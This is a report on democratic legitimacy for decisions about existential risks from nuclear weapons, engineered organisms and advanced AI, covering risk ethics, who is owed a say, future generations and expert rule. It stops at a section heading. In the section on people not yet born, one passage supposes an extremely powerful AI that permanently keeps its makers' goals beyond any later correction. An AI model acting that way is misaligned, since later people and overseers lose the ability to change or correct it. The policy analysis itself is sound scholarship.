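# Democratic Decisions about Existential Risks from New Technologies

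## The question and the ideas it rests on

Some technologies may carry a risk of ending humanity or permanently ruining its prospects. Nuclear weapons, engineered organisms and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are the usual examples. In each case a small number of people, such as heads of government, laboratory scientists or company executives, can decide to take a risk that everyone else is then exposed to. Philosophers and political scientists disagree about whether the wider public has a right to a say, and whether giving it one would make the world safer.

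In November 2025 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* broadcast an interview with Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude. The interviewer, Anderson Cooper, remarked that nobody had voted on the changes AI was bringing. Amodei agreed and said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions. Cooper then asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of the rival company OpenAI. Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Rogelberg, 2026, *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'*).

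Some commentators were sceptical of the admission. Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025) complained that Amodei favours the kind of regulation his own company can afford. When the clip circulated again on social media in late November 2026, a columnist at Townhall, a conservative American site, rejected the premise of Cooper's question, arguing that voters fear the new and that a society that voted on every advance would stop advancing. A vote can make a decision legitimate without making it competent, and much of the philosophical literature depends on this distinction.

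### Existential risk and emerging technology

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Ord (2020) defines existential risks as "risks that threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction is the clearest case, but Ord also includes a permanent worldwide collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia. He excludes disasters that humanity could recover from, however terrible, so a new dark age would not qualify if it eventually ended.

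Porter and Gibbons offer a variant in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*. They take from the American philosopher John Rawls the idea that people have two moral powers: the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity for a conception of the good, or a view of what makes a life worth living. They define an existential catastrophe as an event that would permanently destroy humanity's ability to develop and exercise those powers. Both definitions cover extinction and inescapable tyranny. They could differ over a world where people lived freely and justly forever but never got beyond the technology of 1900, because much of humanity's potential would arguably be lost while both moral powers remained intact.

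Whether a future has lost most of its "potential" is a value judgment that depends on what one thinks the future is for, and citizens disagree about that. *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (Schmidt and Barrett 2023) avoids the term "existential risk" on the ground that the line between a non-extinction catastrophe and a lesser change in humanity's long-run course is fuzzy. This difficulty does not arise with extinction. In this report, an existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could become.

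An emerging technology is one still in development, with large effects that nobody yet understands well. *What Is an Emerging Technology?* (Rotolo, Hicks and Martin, 2015) compares twelve earlier studies to reach a fuller definition with five attributes: radical novelty, relatively fast growth, coherence (the technology stays recognisable as one thing over time), prominent impact, and uncertainty and ambiguity. Novelty can come from putting an old device to a new use. Wireless, for example, began as laboratory equipment for measuring electromagnetic waves and later carried messages and voices.

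Democracies have trouble making decisions about new technologies whose effects are both large and uncertain. The largest effects lie in the future, so the public has to decide without the facts that would settle the matter, and by the time those facts are known the technology may be everywhere. Nuclear weapons passed this stage long ago, but they are relevant here because democracies have eight decades of experience with them to learn from.

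### Legitimacy, equal say and the reasons for democracy

Legitimacy is the right to make decisions that bind other people. Schmidt and Barrett explain that a legitimate government, at a minimum, does no wrong by using its power. On a more contested reading, people also have a duty to obey it. Philosophers disagree about where the right comes from. Some trace it to the consent of the governed, some to a fair democratic procedure, and some to laws that all reasonable people could accept in light of their own values. None of these views makes a decision legitimate just because it is good. A dictator who banned a dangerous experiment would have no right to make that decision, even though it was a good one, while a parliament might have every right to permit the experiment even if people died as a result.

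Equal say is the principle that each member of a political community should have the same basic power over its collective decisions. Its familiar form is one person, one vote, along with equal access to public office. Rawls counted these political liberties among the things that justice guarantees. This stronger claim, called democratic justice, is that a community owes its members an equal say as a matter of justice, whether or not giving them one produces better results.

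Deliberation is the joint weighing of reasons and evidence before a decision. Deliberation and voting can each happen without the other. A committee can deliberate for a year and then leave the decision to a minister, and a referendum can be held after a month of campaigning on slogans, with hardly any deliberation.

Theorists give two kinds of reason for valuing the equal say that democracy provides. Intrinsic reasons concern the procedure itself, which may realise freedom, equality, fairness or collective self-rule whatever the outcome. Instrumental reasons concern its results. Schmidt and Barrett cite research suggesting that democracies have stronger economic growth and better human rights records, and go to war less, especially with one another. Most theorists accept both kinds of reason, and in ordinary politics they can usually do so without having to choose between them.

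Suppose a panel of experts were more likely than an electorate to keep humanity alive. An instrumentalist, who judges democracy by its results, would let the experts decide. Someone who values democratic procedure for its own sake would think everyone else lost something by not having a say, even if letting the experts decide was the right thing to do.

### Three ways for citizens to hold power

Elections are only one means of control. In a study of whether democracies can govern their nuclear arsenals, van Buuren, in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, distinguishes three modes:

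- **Representative:** citizens choose the people who decide and can remove them, as when voters turn out a government over its energy policy.
- **Pluralist:** organisations outside the state press the interests of a group of citizens, as when a labour union lobbies for safer factories.
- **Participatory:** citizens take part in the decision themselves, as in a referendum or on a citizens' panel, a small group of ordinary people who hear evidence, deliberate and then recommend or decide.

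A policy is under democratic control, in this sense, if at least one of the modes gives citizens meaningful power over it. All the modes depend on political freedom, political equality and enough information to judge what the government is doing. The definition does not depend on what ends the people pursue or how well things turn out, so one can ask whether citizens controlled a decision without first agreeing on whether it was right.

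Seen this way, Cooper's question addressed only part of the issue. Nobody elects the head of a drug company either, but elected legislators write the rules on testing drugs. Congress, however, had passed no law requiring commercial AI developers to test their systems for safety, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, which left the companies largely to police themselves. By Rogelberg's count, 38 states had adopted transparency or safety measures for AI by February 2026.

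The pluralist mode was also in use that same month, when Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a super PAC (an American campaign fund that can spend without limit) focused on AI safety and regulation. Public First Action opposed other super PACs backed by OpenAI's investors. Pluralist influence depends on money, reputation and rhetorical skill, and van Buuren counts it as democratic only so far as an organisation's power is roughly proportional to the share of the population it represents. A contest between super PACs funded by AI companies and their investors falls well short of that standard.

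### What sets these decisions apart

Citizens can control policy by agreeing to it beforehand and by holding officials to account afterwards. Ordinary politics relies heavily on the second. Suppose a parliament passes a bad tax law. Firms leave, revenue falls short, voters grow angry, and the next parliament repeals it. The law does real harm, but the country recovers and learns something. Now suppose a laboratory releases an engineered organism that reproduces in the wild and turns out to be deadly. Voters can remove the government that allowed the release, and courts can jail the scientists, but neither can bring the organism back under control.

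An existential catastrophe may leave no voters to respond to it, which is why Ord holds that existential risks call for foresight rather than trial and error. Many ordinary policy decisions also have permanent effects. Schmidt and Barrett note that between 20 and 35 per cent of the carbon dioxide people emit today can stay in the atmosphere for thousands of years. But a society with a damaged climate can still change its policies, adapt and do better next time, which nobody could do after an existential catastrophe.

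The harm also crosses borders and generations. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, an American warship dropped depth charges as warning shots near the Soviet submarine B-59. The submarine's captain was out of radio contact and did not know whether war had begun. He ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer consented. Vasili Arkhipov, the commander of the whole flotilla, happened to be on board and refused to consent. Ord judges that a launch would most likely have led to full-scale nuclear war.

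Almost none of the people who would have died in that war had any influence, even indirect, over the three officers. People not yet born had no influence over anyone, because they cannot vote, lobby or buy things. Democratic procedures normally include only the citizens of one state at one time. Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it, which would include far more people.

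Experts dispute the probabilities. Ord puts the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at roughly 1 in 6. Porter and Gibbons cite this figure alongside his estimate of 1 in 1,000,000,000 for a catastrophic stellar explosion. The Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger has estimated a greater than 10% chance of human extinction from AI within ten years, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*. In the September 2026 interview described in that article, Amodei declined to give a number, arguing that a single percentage makes the outcome sound like a roll of the dice when it depends on what companies and governments do. Some in Silicon Valley think he exaggerates the danger to help his business.

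Past cases cannot settle the argument, because nobody has a count of existential catastrophes like the rough yearly count of house fires that insurers have. Amodei's point also complicates any procedure that begins with an expert estimate. If the probability depends on what people later decide, experts can at best give conditional estimates, one for each course of action. The public would still have to judge which course its leaders and companies would actually follow.

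Lastly, private actors often develop new technologies before states do. States built the first nuclear weapons, but companies are building the most advanced AI. Amodei said in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* in September 2026 that he had always found it "very strange" for a private company to be doing this. He favoured some form of joint oversight by democratically elected governments, and feared that any single government could abuse the technology as easily as a company could.

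When companies deploy a technology before the public has decided whether to allow it, they change what the public has to decide. A legislature can prevent a new tax by doing nothing, but doing nothing about a technology already in use lets the companies' decision to deploy it stand. Legislatures considering AI in late 2025 were in this position, since the technology was already in wide use and Anthropic alone had around 300,000 business customers, according to CBS News.

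The columnist at Townhall would reply that executives already answer to the free market, which punishes bad risks, and to a government that regulates the effects of what they build. That defence is reasonable for most products but weakest for existential risks, because the market penalises a company only after the harm, and only if customers survive. The penalty also cannot exceed what the company is worth, while the loss could fall on everyone alive and everyone who would have lived later.

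### Two questions

One question is what justice requires of the procedure by which people decide whether to run an existential risk, and another is which procedure would lower the risk. The answers may coincide, since an open public debate could be fair to everyone and also reveal mistakes that a small group would miss, but they may also conflict. Porter and Gibbons doubt that democracy always minimises existential risk, and they count this as a reason, though not necessarily a decisive one, against treating democracy as a requirement of justice.

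Evidence about which political systems lower existential risk has to be indirect, because researchers can't compare how systems perform across several existential catastrophes. They have to ask instead how well a system promotes informed, rational and long-term decisions in general. Researchers don't need this evidence to assess whether a decision procedure is just, but the answer depends on which people the procedure has to count, and in particular on whether they include foreigners and people not yet born.

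## Who is owed a say, now and in the future

One argument for giving everyone a say rests on the ethics of imposing risk. Anyone who exposes others to a serious danger owes them a justification, and a technology that could end humanity endangers everyone. So everyone has a claim to a say in whether to go ahead with it. In *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, Rost (2026) reports that prominent researchers have drawn a similar conclusion about superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best human abilities in nearly every field) and regard building it without humanity-wide consent as an impermissible imposition.

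Each step is open to challenge. The last is the weakest, because owing someone a justification is different from owing them a vote.

### What people owe to those they put at risk

Risk analysts usually multiply the probability of a harm by its severity and compare the result with the expected benefits. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, objects that this method ignores who bears the danger and who profits. He imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can either send in the only competent repairman, who would have a 90 per cent chance of dying in an explosion, or vent the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a one in 1,000 chance of death. Venting would kill ten people on average and the repair fewer than one, so by this method the manager should send the repairman. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse to expose one man to so much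 danger.

The usual defence of expected-value arithmetic is that it gives the best results over many decisions. If making seat belts compulsory cuts expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300, it will reliably save about 100 people a year, because chance evens out over a large number of accidents. But Hansson gives nuclear war as an example of an effect too extreme for any number of other decisions to balance, and the same is true of any existential catastrophe.

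He therefore starts from the person at risk. In his view, everyone has a right not to have their health or property endangered by other people's actions, though strong enough reasons can override it. It is hard to say which reasons are strong enough. A strict reading of the right would ban nearly everything, since even driving to work slightly raises the chance that a stranger dies. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a probability of harm can still violate someone's rights, and nobody has found a principled cut-off. Most people would agree, as the reference entry *Risk Ethics* puts it, that a driver may not run a one in ten chance of hitting a pedestrian but may run a one in a billion chance. It is much less clear where between the two the risk becomes permissible, and the answer presumably depends on the purpose of the journey.

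Requiring everyone's consent doesn't solve the problem, because it would give everyone a veto. A pedestrian could keep every car out of town, and a driver could stop the pedestrian from heating her house with coal. Hansson calls the result "a society of stalemates".

A veto can also do harm. Suppose an engineered virus could cure a disease that kills a million people a year, but each year of production carried a one in a million chance of an accident that killed everyone. With eight billion people alive, the accident would kill 8,000 people a year on average, not counting the generations who would never live. If one objector vetoed the cure, the disease would go on killing a million people a year. The patients could fairly ask why the objector's fear should count for more than their lives. The objector could partly answer that Hansson's right protects people from dangers that others create,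 and that the objector did not create the disease. A ban could also be lifted later, unlike an extinction, though too late for the patients who had died in the meantime. The objector's position deserves weight, but it is hard to see how it could deserve a veto.

Hansson looks for a rule between these extremes by trying out five conditions under which others may expose a person to a risk:

1. *The benefits to anyone at all outweigh it.* A factory could then endanger its neighbours to enrich people who live elsewhere.
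2. *The benefits to her outweigh it.* She gains nothing from most strangers' driving, so she could stop the traffic.
3. *It belongs to a practice in which several people run the same risk, and she gains more from the practice than she risks.* Driving is now allowed, but people cannot trade one kind of risk for another.
4. *It belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.* She may live beside a factory whose products she never buys, and use the products of another factory that endangers somebody else. But a society could also load the dangerous work onto a lower class that gained almost nothing from the arrangement.
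5. *The system works to her advantage and is also equitable.* She must get a fair share of the benefits.

Hansson tentatively proposes the fifth condition, but existential risks fit it badly. He describes a long exchange in which people put up with fumes from one factory and get medicines from another. An existential catastrophe would end this exchange, and nobody would get the benefits meant to make up for the risk. Even if no catastrophe happens, a farmer in a poor country may face the same risk as the shareholders of the company that creates it but get far less of the gains, and that inequality alone would count against the project.

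Hansson's rule supports only a claim to fair treatment, and a wise and honest regulator could in principle satisfy it without asking anyone. It supports a claim to a say only if we add that people disagree about what counts as an advantage and what share is fair, and that nobody has an obvious right to settle this for everyone else. I think most democrats would grant both points. Together with the rule, they support a claim to help set the terms, which is much weaker than a veto. If all eight billion people could vote and 60 per cent approved a dangerous technology, more than three billion would still face a risk they had voted against.

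The remaining premise is that the technology exposes everyone to danger, and its developers may reply that the danger is negligible. Hansson points out that someone who has checked a revolver may say he knows it is empty, yet reasonably refuse to let another person point it at his head and pull the trigger. People rightly reopen a settled question when more depends on the answer. Hansson adds that for non-experts, the chance that the experts are wrong may be the larger part of the risk. If physicists calculate that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of disaster, the chance of a mistake in their theory may well be higher. This is a reason to recheck the calculation, though it would be a poor reason to treat every imaginable disaster as a serious possibility.

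### One laboratory and eight billion people

Suppose a laboratory in a country of ten million citizens wants to run an experiment with a one in a million chance of killing everyone on Earth. The government explains the danger honestly, the public debates it for a year, and a majority votes yes in a referendum. This is about as democratic as a decision gets within one country, but the country's citizens are only about one in 800 of the people in danger.

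Political theorists call the question of who should take part in which decisions the boundary problem. Citizens can't settle it by voting, because they would first need to know who may vote. *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (Bowman, 2022) collects eleven papers on the subject.

Under the all-affected principle, the referendum leaves out nearly everyone who should have a say. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray 2024) opens with a similar case from Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some places get milder weather and others get worse storms. Foreign governments have no democratic means of influencing what happens in Texas, so they send spies, and one sends soldiers. The principle would give people in those countries a say even if every American supported the scheme.

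Who should get a vote depends on whether "affected" refers to actual or possible effects. If only actual effects count, nobody can draw up the list of voters until after the decision. In the laboratory case, foreigners would get a vote only if the experiment killed them, which would be absurd. The political theorist Robert Goodin counts possible effects instead. In an influential 2007 article that Fung and Gray discuss, he concludes that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them. In his paper for Bowman's volume, Goodin adds that national electorates once made sense because people mostly dealt with those who lived nearby. Now that people regularly affect others far away, he thinks the same reasoning supports votes for people abroad.

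Robert Dahl, the American political scientist who gave the all-affected principle its best-known modern wording, thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he came to worry about it. A friend from Latin America had told him, half seriously, that Latin Americans should vote in United States elections, and Dahl could not dismiss the idea. He also saw that one city might need different electorates for schools and for zoning. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts Goodin's expansive reading of the principle as the only coherent one, but argues that this reading makes it useless for its original purpose of drawing boundaries between electorates.

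These are good objections to using the all-affected principle in ordinary politics, but they have much less force in the laboratory case, where the danger reaches everyone and there is no boundary to draw. Deciding how much influence each person should get is also easier. The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has argued since 2005 that influence should vary with how much a decision affects someone. Here everyone could lose their life, so his version comes close to one person, one vote. The stakes still differ somewhat, because a child has more years to lose than a pensioner and the host country would get more of the jobs and prestige.

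The all-subjected principle gives a say only to people whom a decision binds or coerces. Ludvig Beckman, a political theorist who defends it, holds that a law binds anyone it places legal duties on. A licence for the experiment places duties on the laboratory and perhaps on local residents, but not on a fisherman in Peru. The experiment might kill him, but the host country has never claimed authority over him, so on this reading the national referendum was enough.

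Goodin and Arrhenius, writing together in Bowman's volume, doubt that the principle can deliver such a tidy result. Suppose the law says that anyone in the country who runs a physics experiment must meet certain safety standards. They set out three ways to decide who is subject to a law like this:

- **Narrow scope:** only people who meet the law's conditions are subject to it. The experimenters alone would then vote on their own safety rules.
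- **Wide scope:** everyone in the world has a conditional duty to meet the standards *if* they are in the country and run such an experiment. The fisherman would then vote as well.
- **Mixed scope:** only people in the country are subject to the law, but all of them are, whether or not they run experiments. This gives the electorate that defenders of the principle want, but it assumes from the start that borders decide who counts.

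Another version of the all-subjected principle is based on coercion. Van Buuren applies it to nuclear weapons. A state that threatens nuclear retaliation uses the prospect of violence to limit what people in other countries can do politically, and the threat reaches the whole world. Both principles therefore imply that no single state's population is the right electorate for nuclear policy, and van Buuren describes the rest of humanity as living under an oligarchy of nine nuclear-armed states. A laboratory running a dangerous experiment, however, isn't threatening anyone in order to change their behaviour. On the coercion version, then, the fisherman should have a say over missiles but not over the experiment, though either could kill him. That makes sense if democracy exists to control those who give orders, but little sense if people are owed a say because others impose risks on them.

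If the all-affected principle is right, no national vote on the experiment can be fully democratic, however fair it is within the country. One could reply by rejecting the principle. The philosopher David Miller criticises both principles in Bowman's volume and asks theorists to work from democratic values, especially political equality and solidarity. One could argue on this basis that a world electorate with no shared institutions or public debate would not really be a democracy. Even if so, it does not follow that ten million people may risk everyone else's lives.

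Another reply is that people can have a say without having a vote. Fung and Gray list weaker kinds of influence, such as the right to speak before a council, or a legal duty on decision-makers to review the effects on outsiders. Even without a world parliament, the host country could publish its risk estimate, let foreign scientists check it, and give other governments a fixed period to object.

Van Buuren's third point is that partial control is worth having even with the wrong electorate. Dutch citizens lacked even partial control in the 1980s, when nuclear weapons on Dutch territory were secretly replaced despite the largest protests in the country's history. A referendum of ten million people falls far short of one of eight billion, but it gives many more people a say than a decision by the laboratory's director.

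### People not yet born

Arrhenius thinks the all-affected principle also gives future people a claim to influence. They cannot vote, but proxies can act for them, as they can for living people who cannot vote. In Bowman's volume, Arrhenius works out what would happen if every possible future person had a "guardian angel" who voted in that person's interest, with each vote weighted by how much the person stood to gain or lose.

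Arrhenius shows that the voting scheme ranks futures by their total welfare, as total utilitarians do. Suppose the choice is between a future with ten billion people, each with a welfare of 100, and a future with two trillion different people, each with a welfare of 1. The first group's angels cast votes worth 1,000 billion in total and the second group's cast votes worth 2,000 billion, so the second future wins. The scheme therefore leads to what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives. One can take this as a refutation of the scheme or, as Arrhenius points out, as a new argument for the conclusion.

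The scheme also assumes that existing can be better for a person than never existing. Many philosophers deny this, and their doubts are closely related to the non-identity problem, which Parfit made famous. Which people are born depends on who meets whom and when they conceive. A large public policy changes both, so after a few generations the population will be entirely different from the one that would otherwise have lived. If a government uses up a natural resource and people 200 years later are poorer as a result, but their lives are still worth living, they can't complain that the policy made them worse off, because without it they would never have been born.

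In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, Tännsjö concludes that we cannot affect people who live several generations from now. He regards this as good news for the all-affected principle, since nobody then has to find a way to include them.

His argument proves less about existential risk than it seems to. Billions of the possible victims are already alive, and many children born this year can expect to live to the end of the century. A permanent tyranny could also make people's lives so bad that they would have been better off never being born, or they could at least say that their lives were bad in themselves.

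The case for giving future people a say is hardest to make when extinction would prevent them from ever being born. If never existing cannot be bad for anyone, these people have no interests at stake, and a proxy would have nobody to represent. Someone might still think that extinction would be terrible because it would prevent so many good lives or cut short what humanity has been trying to do, but these are reasons for living people to vote against the experiment, not reasons to give the unborn votes.

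Giving future people votes might not protect them. Running the experiment would slightly change many people's lives, and eventually change who was born. Under Arrhenius's scheme, the angels of people who would be born only if the experiment went ahead would vote for it, and the angels of those who would be born only if it did not would vote against. If both groups were the same size and their lives equally good, the one in a million chance of extinction would decide the matter in favour of a ban, unless the experiment also offered a small expected gain in future welfare.

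The all-subjected principle raises the separate question of whether the living rule future people. According to Schmidt and Barrett, Beckman argued in 2009 that they do not, because future people can repeal or change the laws they inherit. In *Democratic Legitimacy and Decisions for the Future* (2025), Beckman replies to the philosopher Axel Gosseries, who holds that present decisions do govern future people. Beckman argues that imposing a burden on people is neither necessary nor sufficient for governing them. He thinks de facto authority, meaning authority that holds in practice, matters more, and that one generation is unlikely ever to have it over another. The philosopher Tyler John disagrees, arguing that whatever makes rulers answerable to the living, whether coercion, domination or subordination, also holds between generations.

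Beckman's point about repeal as a safeguard seems right for most legislation. Thomas Jefferson wanted to go further and let all laws lapse after 19 years, so that each generation could make its own. But neither repeal nor expiry would help after the laboratory's accident, because extinction would leave no parliament to withdraw the licence.

But it does not quite refute him, because the last generation before an extinction has no successors to rule. An inescapable tyranny is a better counterexample, since later people would exist and would live under arrangements they could not change. Beckman could answer that these people would be ruled by the tyrants of their own day rather than by those who set up the system. That answer fails if the system runs itself. Schmidt and Barrett mention one such possibility, an extremely powerful AI that permanently keeps the goals its makers first gave it.

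*Why Democrats Should Be Committed to Future Generations* avoids the puzzles about identity and authority by arguing that democracy involves taking turns at ruling, so each generation owes the next a fair turn. This duty depends only on the expectation that somebody will be born, not on who it will be. A generation that risks extinction risks depriving all later generations of their turn.

### Why elections shorten horizons

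One might expect present voters to guard against an existential catastrophe out of self-interest, since it would kill or enslave them too. Many also seem to care about the long term. Schmidt and Barrett cite surveys by Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter in which most lawyers and laypeople said the law should protect future people much more than it does now.

Elected politicians have weaker reasons to act on this. Porter and Gibbons explain that politicians who want re-election do best with policies whose benefits voters can see soon, and can leave the costs to later generations, who cannot vote them out. Many politicians also depend on money from organisations that want quick results. These incentives especially discourage precautions against rare disasters. Ord estimates a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe this century, which comes to about 0.7 per cent per four-year term if spread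 evenly. At that rate, a government that ignored the danger would almost certainly leave office before anything went wrong, so voters would see no benefit from heavy spending on prevention.

Some causes of short-termism have nothing to do with elections and affect dictators too. Porter and Gibbons note that people in every political system tend to prefer certain benefits now to uncertain ones later, and to worry more about vivid dangers than about those they know only from data. Schmidt and Barrett know of only one systematic attempt to measure how well governments pursue long-run goals, an index of "intergenerational solidarity", and it found a strong positive correlation with democracy. Authoritarian governments also have poor environmental records.

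This correlation can't show that elections make countries plan further ahead, since democracies also tend to be richer, and Porter and Gibbons doubt that democratic institutions explain why democracies do better. But it makes it hard to argue that a country would plan further ahead if it stopped holding elections. Keeping elections and adding something to them is more promising.

### Institutions for future generations

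Supporters of special institutions for the future defend them on two grounds, according to *Democracy and Future Generations* (Blog of the American Philosophical Association, 2025). The first is that the institutions would protect future people's rights and share costs more fairly between generations. The second is that they would correct a lack of legitimacy in decisions that neglect people whose basic interests are at stake. The proposals differ widely in how much they could do about existential risk.

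**Youth quotas** reserve seats in parliament for young people, such as two of the 80 seats in Rwanda's lower house. A 25-year-old may have sixty years ahead of her and so has more reason than a 70-year-old to care about a danger that might arrive in 2070. But young politicians want re-election and promotion as much as older ones do, and sixty years is short compared with the periods considered in this debate.

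**Age-weighted votes** would apply the same idea to the whole electorate. If votes were proportional to remaining life expectancy, a 20-year-old with sixty years left would have four times the vote of someone with fifteen left. Supporters can argue that this treats people equally over a whole life, since everyone who lives long enough passes through every age. But voters would still have an unequal say in any given election, and the proposal depends on young people voting with their later decades in mind. In Bowman's volume, Gosseries finds the main arguments for such weights somewhat plausible at first, but concludes that they face serious and perhaps insurmountable objections.

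**Chambers chosen by lot** deal with the incentives more directly. In a 2021 essay on longtermist institutional reform, John and the philosopher William MacAskill proposed a legislative house for future generations with randomly selected members. Members would not have to win re-election or raise campaign money. But voters could not remove a bad member, and people picked at random have the same psychological bias towards the present as everyone else. A lottery also gives each citizen an equal chance of power, not an equal say. I expect such a chamber to help most where politicians already know what the long-term interest requires but have too much to lose by acting on it.

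**Constitutional clauses** take some questions away from the current majority and give them to judges. Germany's constitution obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life with future generations in mind. In 2021 the Constitutional Court found part of the country's climate law unconstitutional because it left too much of the emissions reduction until after 2030, and parliament passed stricter targets within months. This was a success, but the people who sued were already alive, many of them young, and the court relied heavily on their own future freedoms. Courts also work slowly and usually need evidence of harm, so such a clause would be much harder to enforce against a laboratory whose experiment was almost certainly safe.

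**Impact assessments for posterity**, which John and MacAskill also recommend, would make governments publish a proposal's expected long-run effects before adopting it, much as many countries already require for environmental effects. They are inexpensive and would fit the laboratory case well, because the government would have to state in writing the risk to foreigners and later generations. But a government can publish an alarming assessment and go ahead anyway. A stronger proposal would let a fixed minority of legislators delay a bill, or force a referendum on it, if they believed it would seriously harm posterity. That power could be valuable where a mistake would be permanent, though a minority could also abuse it to obstruct ordinary laws.

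The remedies that countries have tried most are ombudsmen and parliamentary committees. The political philosopher Simon Caney included a parliamentary committee for the future and an independent council in a package of five reforms, published in 2016 in a collection edited by Iñigo González-Ricoy and Gosseries. Future people have not appointed anyone to represent them, but Beckman, although he doubts that we rule future people, argues that a claim to represent someone can sometimes be democratically legitimate without their authorisation. In practice, these bodies have had more trouble with current politicians than with the question of authorisation.

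Hungary created the most powerful office for future generations. Its parliament established the post of commissioner in 2007 and filled it the following year. The commissioner could investigate complaints, comment on bills and intervene in court to protect the environment. The office lasted about four years in that form. When a new constitution took effect in 2012, the government merged Hungary's separate ombudsmen into one office and gave responsibility for future generations to a deputy, who can propose action but depends on the chief ombudsman to take it. Israel's parliament had already let a similar commission lapse in 2006, five years after creating it. Two cases are too few to prove a rule, but a parliament that can create such an office through ordinary politics can generally abolish it the same way.

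Wales gave its commissioner weaker powers. A 2015 Act requires public bodies to take the long term into account, and the Future Generations Commissioner, a post dating from 2016, can review their decisions and make recommendations. The bodies must respond publicly, but the commissioner cannot overrule them. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, campaigned against a planned motorway around Newport, and the Welsh government cancelled it in 2019. It is hard to say how much she contributed, because the road was also very expensive. Derek Walker succeeded her in 2023. The commissioner's authority extends only to Welsh public bodies, so it would largely not cover a private laboratory in Cardiff.

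Finland's Committee for the Future is the longest-lasting body of its kind. Parliament set it up temporarily in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. Its 17 members are ordinary members of parliament. They respond to the government's report on the future once each term and study the social effects of new technologies. The committee handles almost no legislation and cannot block anything, which may be partly why successive parliaments have kept it.

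## Whether citizens or experts judge these risks better

Even a community that gives everyone a say and reserves seats for future generations could suffer a catastrophe because the people deciding misunderstood the danger. Porter and Gibbons note that properly assessing the risk from AI with the wrong goals requires a good grasp of computer science and decision theory, which few voters have. An old answer is to leave such decisions to experts. Research on voters offers some support for this answer, and research on experts much less.

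### Dahl on guardianship

Robert Dahl used the term "guardianship", after the guardians in Plato's *Republic*, for rule by a minority chosen for its superior knowledge and virtue. He examined it in his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985). A shorter version appears in *Las armas nucleares* (Dahl 1985), a lecture he gave in Chile that March, when the country was under military rule.

True guardians would need to understand what is good for the public, know how to achieve it, and be willing to put it ahead of their own interests. Dahl thought nuclear weapons made the best case for guardianship, because few issues are as complex and none could harm so many people. He refused to dismiss the idea just because dictators had abused it, since democratic ideals would also look bad if people judged them by their worst uses. Arms Control Wonk's *The Well-Read Wonk on Democracy & the Bomb* (2016)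 quotes a 1953 essay in which he had already placed atomic energy in "a growing class of situations" to which traditional democratic processes are poorly suited.

Dahl's main reply is that nuclear policy depends on moral judgment as much as on technical knowledge. He asks the reader to choose between two strategies. The first offers a good chance of avoiding nuclear war indefinitely, but a war would kill almost everyone in the United States. The second offers a much lower chance of avoiding war, but a war would kill about a quarter of the population. If the chance of war were 10 per cent under the first and 40 per cent under the second, each would kill about a tenth of the population on average. Someone who cared most about keeping the peace would choose the first, and someone who cared most about the country's survival would choose the second. Knowing physics can help someone estimate the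 deaths, but not decide which gamble to take. Dahl sees no reason to think weapons specialists are better than other people at moral questions, and suspects their training may even dull their moral sense.

A defender of guardianship could answer that we should pick people who understand both weapons and morality. Dahl doubts that such people exist, because becoming an expert in one subject means neglecting others, and no single discipline teaches both the moral and the technical side of policy. He proposes testing anyone who claims to have mastered both by having them set out policies in a dozen fields and asking specialists in each field to examine the results.

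Experts' technical judgments also depend on hunches about how the world works. When the United States decided to put several independently aimed warheads on each missile, critics used common sense to predict that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, and arms control became harder. The Pentagon later proposed that both sides return to single warheads.

Dahl also cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Participants were told that a disease would kill 600 people unless the government acted, and were asked to choose between two programmes. One would save 200 people, and the other had a one in three chance of saving all 600 and a two in three chance of saving nobody. Most people chose the first. But when the same options were described as 400 certain deaths or a two in three chance of 600 deaths, most people chose the gamble. Sophisticated respondents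 switched as often as naive ones. Porter and Gibbons cite research suggesting that elected politicians are more prone than average to some framing effects.

Dahl's last objection concerns the guardians' virtue. An elected government can delegate a decision to experts and later take it back, but people who hand all authority to guardians can recover it only by revolution. Subordinates also tend to tell rulers with that much power what they think the rulers want to hear.

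This argument is strong against Plato's guardians but weaker against milder proposals. The philosopher Jason Brennan defends epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, which might give better-informed citizens extra votes while keeping free speech and independent courts. Dahl also shows only that specialists have no special moral competence, not that voters have any. Moral disagreement matters less for some existential risks than for nuclear targeting. Almost everyone agrees that human extinction would be terrible, and virologists are best placed to judge whether an engineered virus can spread through the air.

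Virologists alone should not decide whether a possible cure is worth a one in a million chance of releasing that virus. The obvious compromise is for experts to estimate the risk and for citizens or their representatives to decide how much of it to accept. Dahl's argument allows this, provided that the public can take the authority back. Actual nuclear policy doesn't fit either expert or citizen control very well. Van Buuren finds that one person, the president or prime minister, generally decides whether to launch, and voters rarely choose that person for their knowledge of nuclear strategy.

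### What voters know

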